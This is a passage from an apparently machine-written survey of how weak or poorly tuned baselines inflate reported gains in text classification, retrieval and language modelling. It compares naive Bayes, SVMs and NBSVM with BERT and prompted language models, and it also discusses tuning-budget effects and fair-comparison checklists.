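The ties are less certain than they look, because naive Bayes was scored on the full test sets and the prompted models on only 500 items from each. With 500 items, an accuracy of 89% has a 95% confidence interval of almost three points either way. The AG News comparison may also have favored naive Bayes. In a later experiment in the same paper, naive Bayes scored 85.6% on that task and prompting scored 88.8%, which suggests the 500 items were harder for naive Bayes than the full test set.

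The prompts were basic, and better ones can change scores considerably. In Galke and colleagues' review, GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 91.6 on R52 with 16 randomly chosen examples per class. With the same number of examples, it scored 97.0 when a fine-tuned RoBERTa chose them, the prompt asked for clues and reasoning before the answer, and the outputs of several runs were combined by voting. Sada and colleagues attribute the 397-billion-parameter model's poor topic scores to its tendency to write too much before answering, which a different prompt might have fixed.

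The language models' pretraining data may also have included the Amazon reviews and their ratings, which have been public for years. To test for this contamination, Sada and colleagues repeated the comparison on financial news labelled bearish, bullish or neutral, which is not a standard benchmark. Naive Bayes scored 81.7%, the 27-billion-parameter model 73.0% and the 397-billion-parameter model 63.6%.

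They read this as a sign that the Amazon result partly reflects memorisation, but the two tasks differ in more than whether the models may have seen the data before. The line between "neutral" and "bullish" is a human judgement. Naive Bayes learned it from labelled examples, while the language models were prompted without any. The much smaller fine-tuned DistilBERT also beat naive Bayes by five points on Amazon, so at least part of the advantage on sentiment is probably real.

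In the study's learning curves, naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labels to match the 27-billion-parameter model on 20 Newsgroups, and did not match it on Amazon at any size up to 10,000. DistilBERT overtook naive Bayes at about 250 labels on Amazon and AG News, far fewer than BERT needed to overtake logistic regression in 2020. On 20 Newsgroups, DistilBERT stayed behind naive Bayes at every size.

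### Training time, speed and energy

Cunha and colleagues timed the models in their 22-dataset benchmark on a single machine with one consumer graphics card. The table gives the time to train and test each model on one cross-validation fold, with macro-F1 in brackets. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with QLoRA.

| Collection | Documents | Linear SVM | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
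| Film-review sentences, five grades | 11,855 | 14 seconds (34.8) | 6 minutes (53.8) | 1.4 hours (58.7) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,846 | 2.7 minutes (89.8) | 22 minutes (86.8) | 2.3 hours (90.4) |
| DBLP, computer science papers | 38,128 | 2 minutes (79.7) | 39 minutes (81.4) | 4.7 hours (87.8) |
| MEDLINE, medical abstracts | 860,424 | 44 minutes (80.4) | 16 hours (81.8) | 96 hours (85.6) |

On 20 Newsgroups, Llama took about 50 times as long as the SVM and scored 0.6 points higher. On the film-review sentences, it took over 360 times as long and scored 24 points higher, a gain many users would think worth the hour and a half. Cunha and colleagues report that large language models were 590 times slower than the traditional methods on average, but tiny collections raise that figure. On one, the SVM finished in 0.6 seconds and Llama in 78 minutes. Cunha and colleagues also estimated that running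 the benchmark emitted 1.2 to 6.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each traditional method and about 170 kilograms for each large language model.

Training happens once, but classifying uses computing time for as long as the system runs. Khan and Tiwari timed their TF-IDF classifiers at 1.2 milliseconds per item on one processor thread and Laya at 132 milliseconds on eight. At those speeds, a million messages would take 20 minutes with TF-IDF and about 37 hours with Laya. The fastest shrunken version of Laya for which they give a comparison took 64 milliseconds. However, one copy of Laya handles all the tasks, while the linear method needs labelled examples and a separate classifier for each new question.

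Prompted models are slower still. The 27-billion-parameter model in the naive Bayes study took over 13 seconds per AG News story, including the time it spent writing out its reasoning, while naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds. That ratio exaggerates the difference in practice, because a server can process many texts at once. In a test with batches, naive Bayes classified 7,979 texts a second on a CPU, and a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters classified 200 a second on a GPU. Sada and colleagues put the energy use at about 0.02 joules per text for naive Bayes and 1.7 for the small model. At those rates, ten million texts would use about 0.05 kilowatt-hours with naive Bayes and 4.7 with the small model. The larger models that produced the accuracy scores would use more.

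A simple classifier can also reduce the number of texts a language model has to process. Sada and colleagues sent a text to the language model only when naive Bayes was unsure. On AG News, sending it 24% of the texts gave 89.6% accuracy, slightly better than either model alone. On Amazon, sending it 43% gave 97.2%, close to the language model's score, while on 20 Newsgroups the method brought no gain. They tried many thresholds to get these results, so a threshold picked in advance would probably do a little worse.

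Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025), in *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, used a TF-IDF logistic regression to shorten a language model's prompts. For each text, the regression produces a list of classes that should contain the right one 95% of the time. If the list has one entry, the system accepts it without calling the language model. Otherwise, the prompt includes only the listed classes, with two examples of each. This cut the number of examples by up to 34% and the length of the prompts by up to 25%. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary few-shot prompts on balanced datasets, and better on a dataset of 27 emotions, some of them rare.

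## What makes a baseline strong

The gap between a network and a linear SVM depends partly on how well the SVM was set up. On small collections, HAN trailed the SVM by about one point when Adhikari and colleagues tuned only HAN, and by 14.5 points on average when Resende Cândido tuned only the SVM.

A strong baseline is a suitable existing method, tuned about as carefully as the new method and tested on the same data in the same way. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a baseline "an experimental control". In a drug trial, the control group gets the standard treatment and doctors otherwise treat both groups alike, so a difference in recovery probably comes from the drug. Similarly, researchers can reasonably attribute a difference between two classifiers' scores to the methods only if nothing else differs.

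### Floors, ablations and previous records

Papers on text classification contain several kinds of reference score, and a win over each supports a different conclusion.

| Reference score | How researchers obtain it | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-level floor | Guess at random, or always predict the commonest class | The model has learned something |
| Ablation | Remove one part of the new model and train it again | That part raises the score |
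| Previous best result | Run the highest-scoring existing method, or copy its published score | The new model sets a record |
| Strong baseline | Tune a suitable method, often a simpler one, and test it in the same way | The gain comes from the new method |

*The Dutch Draw* (2022) describes the usual minimum baseline, a dummy classifier that follows a simple rule and learns nothing. This minimum should be higher when researchers use one test set many times and keep the best score. On 100 test items with two equally common classes, a random guesser averages 50% accuracy, but the best of 20 averages about 59%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore recommends using the expected maximum score of several random classifiers as the minimum baseline. Three of the 20 prompting papers it sampled reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those stated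 how often it had used the validation set.

The 2016 paper's HAN with equal weights is an ablation. It shows that attention added 0.6 to 1.6 points, but only a different, simpler model can test whether a recurrent network was necessary. A previous best result can serve as a strong baseline if someone tuned the model well on the same data, but a record on a dataset few people have worked on may be easy to beat.

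### Conditions for a fair comparison

A baseline's method has to suit the task. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, trained two linear models on the same TF-IDF features. Logistic regression reached a validation macro-F1 of 0.868 and a variant of naive Bayes reached 0.717, while a fine-tuned pretrained network reached 0.911. With naive Bayes as the only baseline, the network would have led by 19 points instead of 4. In *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026), a study of ways to combine frozen models, a stronger set of baselines reduced one measured advantage from 0.232 to 0.060.

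The baseline also needs a comparable amount of tuning. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier et al., 2025) recommends giving every method the same configuration budget and including a random baseline in most cases. Bista's criterion for fairness is that each method has a comparable opportunity to perform well. The settings can differ, since an SVM has no learning rate and a network has no $C$. The textbook advises reporting the search space, the number of trials and the metric used to choose between them.

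The baseline and the deep network have to use the same documents, the same split into training and test sets, and the same metric. Matching dataset and metric names don't guarantee this. One column in the HAN paper mixes two versions of Yelp 2015, and macro-F1 has two formulas.

The last condition is reported variance. Retraining a network with new random seeds shows how much its score depends on randomness in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of documents. Drawing new training sets shows the effect of the training documents. The bootstrap shows the effect of the test documents by resampling them with replacement thousands of times and computing the gap between the baseline's score and the network's on each sample. The middle 95% of those gaps is a 95% confidence interval.

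*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) turns similar conditions into a reporting checklist of 32 items in eight groups, agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. Researchers describe how they tuned hyperparameters under item 5e and justify their choice of baselines under item 5f. According to the guidance for 5f, a baseline can be weak if it was not selected by the same procedure as the main model. Item 7b covers uncertainty, and item 6a covers leaks from the test set into preprocessing, such as computing document frequencies on all the documents.

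Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude papers that propose new learning methods, though they think parts of it could help there too. Some evidence suggests that checklists change habits. About half the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data, and more than 75% did the next year, after the conference introduced a checklist. But authors can fill in item 5f with a sentence about a badly tuned SVM, so the item helps only if reviewers read the answer critically.

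### Naive Bayes, bigrams and NBSVM

Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, showed how much the choice of linear model matters by comparing naive Bayes, a linear SVM and a combination of the two called NBSVM on nine datasets. They tested each model on single words alone and with bigrams added, using only whether each word or bigram was present.

NBSVM starts with the naive Bayes scores. For each word $j$, let $p_j$ be the number of positive training documents that contain it, plus a smoothing constant $\alpha$ = 1, and let $q_j$ be the same for negative documents. The log-count ratio is

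$$r_j=\ln\frac{p_j/\sum_k p_k}{q_j/\sum_k q_k}.$$

The weight $r_j$ is positive for words that are more common in positive documents than in negative ones, and zero for words that are equally common in both. Naive Bayes adds up the $r_j$ of the words in a document, plus a constant for how common each class is.

NBSVM then replaces the 1 for each word in a document with $r_j$ and trains a linear SVM on the result. A word with a ratio near zero gets a tiny input value, so the SVM would need a large weight to use it, and the penalty on large weights discourages that. In the last step, NBSVM pulls the SVM's weights towards their average size:

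$$w'=(1-\beta)\,\bar w+\beta w,\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of features. With $\beta$ = 0, every word has the same weight and the scores are proportional to those of naive Bayes. With $\beta$ = 1, the scores come from the SVM alone. Wang and Manning used $\beta$ = 0.25.

The four documents about sport and finance show the effect. "Team" occurs in both sport documents and neither finance document. The smoothed totals are 15 in both classes, so the ratio for "team" is ln(3/1) = 1.099. The table uses $C$ = 1 and the squared slack that Wang and Manning chose.

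| Word | Ratio $r$ | SVM weight $w$ | Weight after averaging $w'$ | Final score $w'r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| team | 1.099 | 0.588 | 0.304 | 0.334 |
| won, match | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| the, lost | 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0 |
| cut, rate | −0.693 | 0.125 | 0.188 | −0.131 |
| bank | −1.099 | 0.588 | 0.304 | −0.334 |

"The bank won" scores −0.334 + 0.131 = −0.203, which correctly classifies it as finance. The SVM alone gives "team" 7.4 times the weight of "won", and naive Bayes gives it 1.6 times the weight. After averaging, the ratio is 2.6.

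The next table gives accuracy on the six datasets that concern opinions. "Words" is the average length of a text.

| Dataset | Words | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes, bigrams | SVM | SVM, bigrams | NBSVM, bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 21 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| Opinion polarity in news | 3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Product reviews | 20 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
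| Subjective or objective | 24 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Full film reviews (2,000) | 787 | 83.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| IMDB film reviews (50,000) | 231 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 91.2 |

Adding bigrams improved accuracy in every case here, by 0.2 to 3 points. On three pairs of newsgroups, however, the change ranged from −0.5 to +1.2 points, and none exceeded Wang and Manning's threshold for statistical significance.

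Naive Bayes did better than the SVM on most of the short texts, and the SVM did clearly better on the long ones. Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently, which does more harm in a long review, where it can count one fact three times from the words "Oscar", "award" and "nominated". Wang and Manning wrote that naive Bayes won on every short-text dataset except news opinion, but in their table the SVM with bigrams also led on product reviews, by 0.8 points, a gap too small to be significant. Ng and Jordan had found that logistic regression usually catches up with naive Bayes as training data grows. On the film-review sentences, naive Bayes was still ahead of the SVM with over 9,000 training examples, so the length of the texts matters as well as their number.

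The choice of variant can determine whether a linear baseline beats a neural network. On the film-review sentences, a 2011 neural network with pretraining scored 77.7. The usual baseline, an SVM on single words, scores 76.2, while NBSVM with bigrams scores 79.4. According to Stanford NLP's project page, *Baselines and Bigrams*, at least two more conference papers from 2012 reported results on these datasets that did not beat a linear classifier with bigrams.

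Wang and Manning set $C$ to 0.1 for the SVM and 1 for NBSVM on every dataset, so some of NBSVM's lead may come from a suboptimal $C$ for the SVM. They also found that trigrams slightly hurt performance, while *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014) reports a gain of 0.6 points from adding them to the same features.

### Searching the settings automatically

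Yogatama and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations*, used a program to choose the settings of a logistic regression: the minimum and maximum n-gram length (up to three words), the weighting (raw counts, TF-IDF or presence only), whether to drop stopwords such as "the", and the type and strength of regularisation. The program trained a classifier with one combination of settings, scored it on validation data, and updated a statistical model of which settings tend to do well. It then tried the combination with the highest expected improvement over the results so far. They allowed only 30 trials per dataset.

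| Task | Best earlier linear score | Logistic regression after search | Best earlier score overall | Features chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 81.8 | 82.4 | 87.8 | words and bigrams, TF-IDF |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.2 | up to trigrams, presence |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 | words and bigrams, presence |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.8 | 87.8 | 84.0 | words and bigrams, presence |

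Logistic regression also produced the earlier linear score on 20 Newsgroups, which was five points lower, but with n-grams of up to five words and a different regulariser. On the other three tasks the gains were under a point, and other methods still scored more than five points higher on the film-review sentences. The IMDB row leaves out NBSVM, which had scored 91.2, because Yogatama and Smith excluded ensembles.

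The best settings found in Yogatama and Smith's search recorded only whether a term was present in seven of their eight tasks, and kept stopwords in six. Bigrams alone worked best for predicting votes from speeches in the US Congress. Yogatama and Smith doubt that an expert would have picked these combinations without the same trial and error.

### The legal-text study in full

Lin and colleagues re-ran part of LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal tasks that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022. They used a linear SVM with TF-IDF on single words and $C$ fixed at 1, and ran it in three versions. The plain version is one-vs-rest with no adjustment for rare labels. The cost-sensitive version multiplies the penalty for errors on positive documents by a factor chosen through cross-validation.

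The third version, threshold tuning, adjusts the cut-off for each label. Suppose a rare label applies to 10 of 1,000 documents. With a cut-off of zero, the SVM correctly labels three of them and produces no false positives, so precision is 1, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.46. With a lower cut-off, it correctly labels seven and produces three false positives, so F1 is 0.70. Cross-validation on the training data finds the best cut-off for each label.

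The table gives micro-F1 scores. The two ECtHR tasks contain cases from the European Court of Human Rights, SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions, EUR-LEX contains European Union laws, LEDGAR contains contract clauses, and UNFAIR-ToS contains sentences from terms of service.

| Task | Average words | SVM, plain | SVM, cost-sensitive | SVM, tuned thresholds | BERT, run by Lin and colleagues | BERT, published in 2022 |
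|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 1,662 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR (B) | 1,662 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SCOTUS | 6,860 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| EUR-LEX | 1,204 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| LEDGAR | 113 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 33 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

Lin and colleagues had searched for good BERT settings, but on ECtHR (A) their BERT scored 9.3 points below the one Chalkidis and colleagues had published. Their score was lower because standard BERT processes only the first 512 word pieces of a text, and these cases are several times that long. Chalkidis and colleagues had split each document into up to 64 segments of 128 pieces, run BERT on each, and combined the results with further layers. When Lin and colleagues did the same, their BERT scored 70.2.

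The BERT score of 61.9 looked suspicious because a plain SVM scored 64.0 after 28 seconds on a CPU, while the BERT search took more than five hours on four GPUs. Without that comparison, 61.9 could pass for a reasonable score on a hard task. The 2022 SVM was also weaker than it could have been. It trailed BERT by 6.7 points on ECtHR (A), and threshold tuning cuts the gap to 2.6. On macro-F1, the tuned SVM beats BERT on the same dataset, 64.9 to 63.6.

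In the published SCOTUS results, even the segmented BERT scored about ten points below the SVM. Its segments together hold at most 8,192 word pieces, and the opinions average 6,860 words, many of which BERT splits into several pieces. The SVM probably used text at the end of long opinions that BERT did not.

The comparison with Lin and colleagues' own BERT gives the SVM an advantage in training data. They trained the SVM on the training and validation documents together, as is usual for linear models, while BERT needed the validation documents to decide when to stop. When they retrained BERT on both sets for the best number of passes, its score on EUR-LEX rose from 70.8 to 75.6, slightly above the tuned SVM's 74.7. The SVM stayed ahead on macro-F1, at 62.7 to 59.2, and on SCOTUS, where retraining raised BERT's score only to 71.4. On UNFAIR-ToS, retraining with default settings lowered BERT's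 macro-F1 from 78.2 to 65.4.

The comparison was also uneven because only the SVM had tuned thresholds. Lin and colleagues say that such methods do not transfer easily to deep networks, which learn all labels together. That is a fair point about reweighting separate classifiers, but anyone can tune the thresholds on a network's outputs after training, as *Baszta* did with its fine-tuned network. A stricter test would tune the thresholds for both models.

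Threshold tuning did not help on every dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, where the classes are balanced, it left the SVM at 85.3. BERT scored 84.0 with default settings, 85.6 after tuning, and 84.9 with whole posts split into segments.

### A recipe for a TF-IDF baseline

The studies above agree well enough to suggest what to try. The ranges in the table are starting points, and the best combination varies between datasets.

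| Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Word n-grams | single words; words and bigrams; up to trigrams for longer texts and larger collections |
| Character n-grams | none; three to five characters |
| Minimum number of documents containing a term | 1, 2, 5 |
| Maximum share of documents containing a term | 90%, 95%, no limit |
| Weighting | TF-IDF with sublinear term frequency; presence only; NBSVM ratios |
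| Stopwords | keep, or test both |
| $C$ | 0.01 to 1,000, in steps of about three times |
| Class weights | equal; balanced |

Recent papers use similar values. *A centroid based framework for text classification in itsm environments* (2025), on IT support tickets, uses words and bigrams that occur in at least two documents and at most 95% of them, and picked $C$ = 0.5 on a validation set. Its SVM also receives sentence vectors from a pretrained network, so it is not a pure bag-of-words model. *Hybrid TF–IDF Logistic Regression and MLP Neural Baseline* (2026), on Indonesian social media, uses an upper document-frequency limit of 90%, sublinear term frequency and $C$ = 2. Both papers use balanced class weights, where a class's weight is the total number of documents divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of documents in that class. With 900 documents in one class and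 100 in the other, the weights are 0.56 and 5.

The grid for $C$ should be wide because good values vary with the term weighting. For a document with 200 different words, a vector that records only which words are present has a length of about 14, while a normalised TF-IDF vector has a length of 1. The same word scores produce much larger totals on the longer vector, so a smaller $C$ may suffice. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending.

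Capping the vocabulary may weaken a baseline. The 2022 legal study kept at most 40,000 terms, although EUR-LEX has 147,465 distinct words. The cap may explain why EUR-LEX was the only task on which Lin and colleagues' untuned SVM beat the study's original SVM.

The order of work matters too:

1. Set the test documents aside, and compute the vocabulary and document frequencies from training documents only.
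2. Try about 30 combinations of settings with cross-validation, judged by the metric that the paper will report.
3. If documents can have several labels, or some classes are rare, tune a cut-off for each label on the held-out folds.
4. Retrain on all the training and validation documents with the chosen settings.
5. Run the result once on the test set, and report an interval and a majority-class floor beside it.

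Step 3 needs care on small collections, where a cut-off chosen from five positive examples can easily be worse than a cut-off of zero. Riekert and colleagues found that the best features change as the training set grows, so a learning curve needs a new search at each size.

### Does tuning old methods waste effort?

A researcher might object that nobody will deploy the SVM, that fine-tuned language models had the top score on 21 of the 22 datasets in the 2025 benchmark, and that working on the SVM leaves less time for the language models.

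The cost is small, at least for computing. Thirty runs of the plain SVM on ECtHR (A) would take about 14 minutes at Lin and colleagues' speed. The larger cost used to be the researcher's own time, and language models have reduced that. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from Nature, Science and Cell-family journals whose original papers had proposed deep learning methods. Each attempt had one script and 30 minutes of CPU time. They measured

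$$\text{strength}=\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}}-M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where each $M$ is a score and the trivial predictor is a chance-level floor. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the automatic baseline matched or beat the published network.

A baseline with a strength of 95% can still make a fifth more errors than the network. This happens if the floor is 50% accuracy, the network gets 90% and the baseline gets 88%, because the baseline then recovers 95% of the gain but has an error rate of 12% instead of 10%. The baselines were not always simple, since Claude could train small neural networks and often used ensembles of decision trees. Claude could also read the task descriptions, which often stated the published score. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines against published scores without retraining the networks. The tasks come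 from the physical and life sciences, so the 95.5% does not carry over to text. The study does show that building a decent baseline no longer takes a specialist days of work. On nine tasks, a five-hour budget raised the average strength only from 0.88 to 0.96, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A better version of the objection is that researchers who run many baselines run them badly. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a study of recommender systems, argues against running as many baselines as possible, because one team rarely gets them all right. It recommends standard benchmarks with fixed splits, and rewarding researchers who improve old methods' results on them. Lin and colleagues' first BERT run shows the danger, and comparing it with their published reference score revealed how far off it was. But copying scores caused the mix-up in the HAN paper.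 Running one or two baselines carefully and checking them against published scores on the same split avoids most of both problems.

How much tuning is worthwhile also depends on the gap between the models. On the film-review sentences with five grades, Llama 3.1 led the SVM by 24 points in the 2025 benchmark, and none of the adjustments in this section gained half as much in accuracy or micro-F1. On LEDGAR or 20 Newsgroups, the models are within a point or two of each other, so the choice of $C$ can change which one wins.

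## How weak baselines inflate reported gains

A reported gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's score in the same comparison. If the baseline is weak, part of the gain is improvement that the researchers could have had from the baseline itself:

$$S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{base}}=\underbrace{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu^{*}_{\text{base}})}_{\text{true improvement}}+\underbrace{(\mu^{*}_{\text{base}}-\mu_{\text{base}})}_{\text{baseline's shortfall}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{noise}}$$

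Each $S$ is a measured score. Each $\mu$ is the average score a method would get over many test sets and random seeds with the settings the researchers gave it, and $\mu^{*}_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's average with its best settings. The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from using only one test set and one training run.

Noise can favour either method, but a baseline's shortfall from its best tuned score can only favour the new one. In the 2022 legal comparison, tuning the SVM's cut-offs removed more than half of BERT's lead on one set of human rights cases. A significance test accounts only for the noise. If the SVM has a poorly chosen $C$, a larger test set makes the gap more statistically significant without correcting the shortfall.

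The new method can also perform below its best, in which case the formula understates what it could do. But researchers adjust the new method throughout development, so its shortfall is usually smaller than the baseline's.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Researchers usually try several settings of a method and keep the one with the best validation score. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how that best score depends on the number of tries. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen setting scores at most $v$. The best of $n$ independent tries is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(v)^n$. If every score lies between $a$ and $b$, the expected best is

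$$E_n=b-\int_a^b F(v)^n\,dv.$$

Suppose all scores between $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. Then $F(v)=(v-a)/(b-a)$, the integral is $(b-a)/(n+1)$, and

$$E_n=b-\frac{b-a}{n+1}.$$

With scores between 80 and 90, this gives:

| Tries | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 88.0 |
| 9 | 89.0 |
| 19 | 89.5 |
| 99 | 89.9 |

If a method's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 80 to 90 depending on its settings, a team that tries one random setting for the baseline and keeps the best of 19 for the same method under a new name will report an average gain of 4.5 points. The "new" method will win 95% of such comparisons, because the baseline's single try is the best of all 20 only one time in 20. Retraining both with new random seeds won't reveal the problem, because each keeps its chosen settings. Even a method that scores one point lower at every setting would lead by an average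 of 3.5 points after 19 tries.

Giving the baseline nine tries cuts the artificial gain from 4.5 points to 0.5. The range of scores matters as much as the number of tries, because a method that is sensitive to its settings gains more from each try. The 4.5 points only illustrate the mechanism, since real scores are not spread evenly and part of the best validation score is luck that won't carry over to the test score.

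For real experiments, Card and colleagues replace $F$ with the scores a team has already observed:

$$\hat E_n=\sum_v v\,\big[\hat F(v)^n-\hat F(v^-)^n\big].$$

Here $\hat F(v)$ is the share of observed scores that are at most $v$, and $\hat F(v^-)$ is the share below $v$. With observed scores of 80, 85 and 90 and $n$ = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the estimate is 87.2.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased and tends to come out too low. It can draw the same trial twice, and the repeat can't raise the best score. The three pairs of different trials have best scores of 85, 90 and 90, which average 88.3. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to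 the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

Card and colleagues applied their method to a common task in this literature, rating the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression on word counts and a CNN. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the CNN had the higher expected accuracy with more. After 50 trials, the best validation score was 39.8 for logistic regression and 40.5 for the CNN. Researchers could therefore have reported either model as the better one, depending on how many trials they ran.

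Card and colleagues also estimated how many tuning trials it took to reach published scores. On SciTail, a dataset about whether one scientific statement follows from another, the word-overlap baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published score, and the SciTail paper's new network needed about 20. Both estimates depend on the search ranges they chose, but the formula shows how this kind of imbalance can inflate a reported gain.

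Readers can rarely check whether a baseline was tuned as much as the new method. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. If a method beats a baseline that had more tuning, the comparison is still safe, because tuning the method further cannot reverse the result.

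### Retrieval gains that did not add up

The longest record of weak baselines comes from research on search engines. Since the 1990s, an evaluation programme called TREC has provided document collections, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Researchers score a ranking by average precision, the mean of the precision at each relevant document's position. If the only two relevant documents are at positions 1 and 4, average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

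Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered a decade of published scores on these collections in *Improvements that don't add up*. A shorter companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), reports that the team went through every paper from the SIGIR conference from 1998 to 2008 and the CIKM conference from 2004 to 2008, and found 108 with usable results. Many of these papers claimed significant improvements, but the scores showed no upward trend, and many new results in 2008 were below the median of the systems that had entered TREC a decade earlier.

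Papers can keep reporting gains without beating the best older systems if each starts from its own low baseline. Suppose ten papers each add a different technique to a system that scores 0.20, and each reaches 0.22. All ten report a 10% gain, even though a well-built older system scores 0.30. Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 on one TREC collection and beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Inconsistent test data also hid the problem, because the 108 papers used 83 different collections, made by splitting or combining 11 original ones.

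The ten techniques may not lift the better system to 0.50, because their effects often overlap. For example, reducing "running" to "run" and adding related words to a query may recover the same missed documents, so the second technique adds little. In experiments with one search engine, Armstrong and colleagues found that the gains from common techniques did add up on average, but not in every combination.

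In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tested whether gains over weak baselines carry over to strong ones. In one study, they applied six techniques for diversifying search results to 71 TREC entries of varying quality. A significant gain over a weak entry was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong entries worse. Testing on several weak baselines gave, at best, some assurance that a technique would not do much harm.

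Kharazmi and colleagues also corrected a common reading of the 2009 survey, that there had been "no progress in ten years." Weak baselines were common, but that reading is too strong. The survey's graphs compared searches that used only a query's short title with TREC's best scores, which usually came from systems that also used a long description of the query. Among title-only searches, published results had beaten the previous best more than once on every collection in the graph Kharazmi and colleagues redrew, and on two collections most of the published results had done so.

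In a later audit, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) extracted scores from 109 papers, most published between 2005 and 2018, all on the same collection, TREC's 2004 Robust collection. They compared these scores mainly with the median TREC entry from 2004, which scored 0.258, and a run of RM3 with default settings. RM3 is an older method that searches once, adds frequent words from the top results to the query, and searches again.

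| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the 2004 median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the 2004 median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

The highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory rather than high scores, so the table overstates the number of failed attempts, though a paper about speed can still use a sensible baseline.

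DRMM, a neural ranking model, had originally raised average precision from 0.255 to 0.279. When Yang and colleagues added it to a well-tuned RM3 baseline in the same study, the score rose from 0.303 to 0.315. The improvement was statistically significant but half the original size, and the original DRMM score was well below the new baseline. Four other neural models gave no significant improvement. All five implementations came from one software package, so the original code might have done better. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a later study with more neural methods and different implementations reached the same finding.

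### Language models and recommender systems

The retrieval baselines were often old methods that few people had cared to tune. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found the same effect among neural networks. They compared the LSTM, then a standard baseline for predicting the next word, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a network designed by automatic search. An automatic tuner ran on the order of 1,500 trials per model.

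The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. The published models had 24 to 28 million parameters, and the tuned ones had 24 million.

| Network | Published result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
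| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automatically designed network | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three models improved, but the LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the others by 3.2 and 4.3, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues judged that a gap of 1.0 was larger than the noise between runs, so the LSTM's lead over the highway network is solid. Its lead over the automatically designed network is less certain, because they tried the LSTM at three depths and the other network at only one. With a single layer each, the two scored 59.5 and 59.7. On a second collection, Wikitext-2, the single-layer LSTM still led by 3.9 points.

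Settings that suited one dataset also transferred badly. A small LSTM scored 83.2 on Wikitext-2 with the best Penn Treebank settings, and 69.1 after tuning on Wikitext-2. A baseline with "standard settings from the literature" can therefore perform far below its potential, even if those settings came from a careful search on another dataset.

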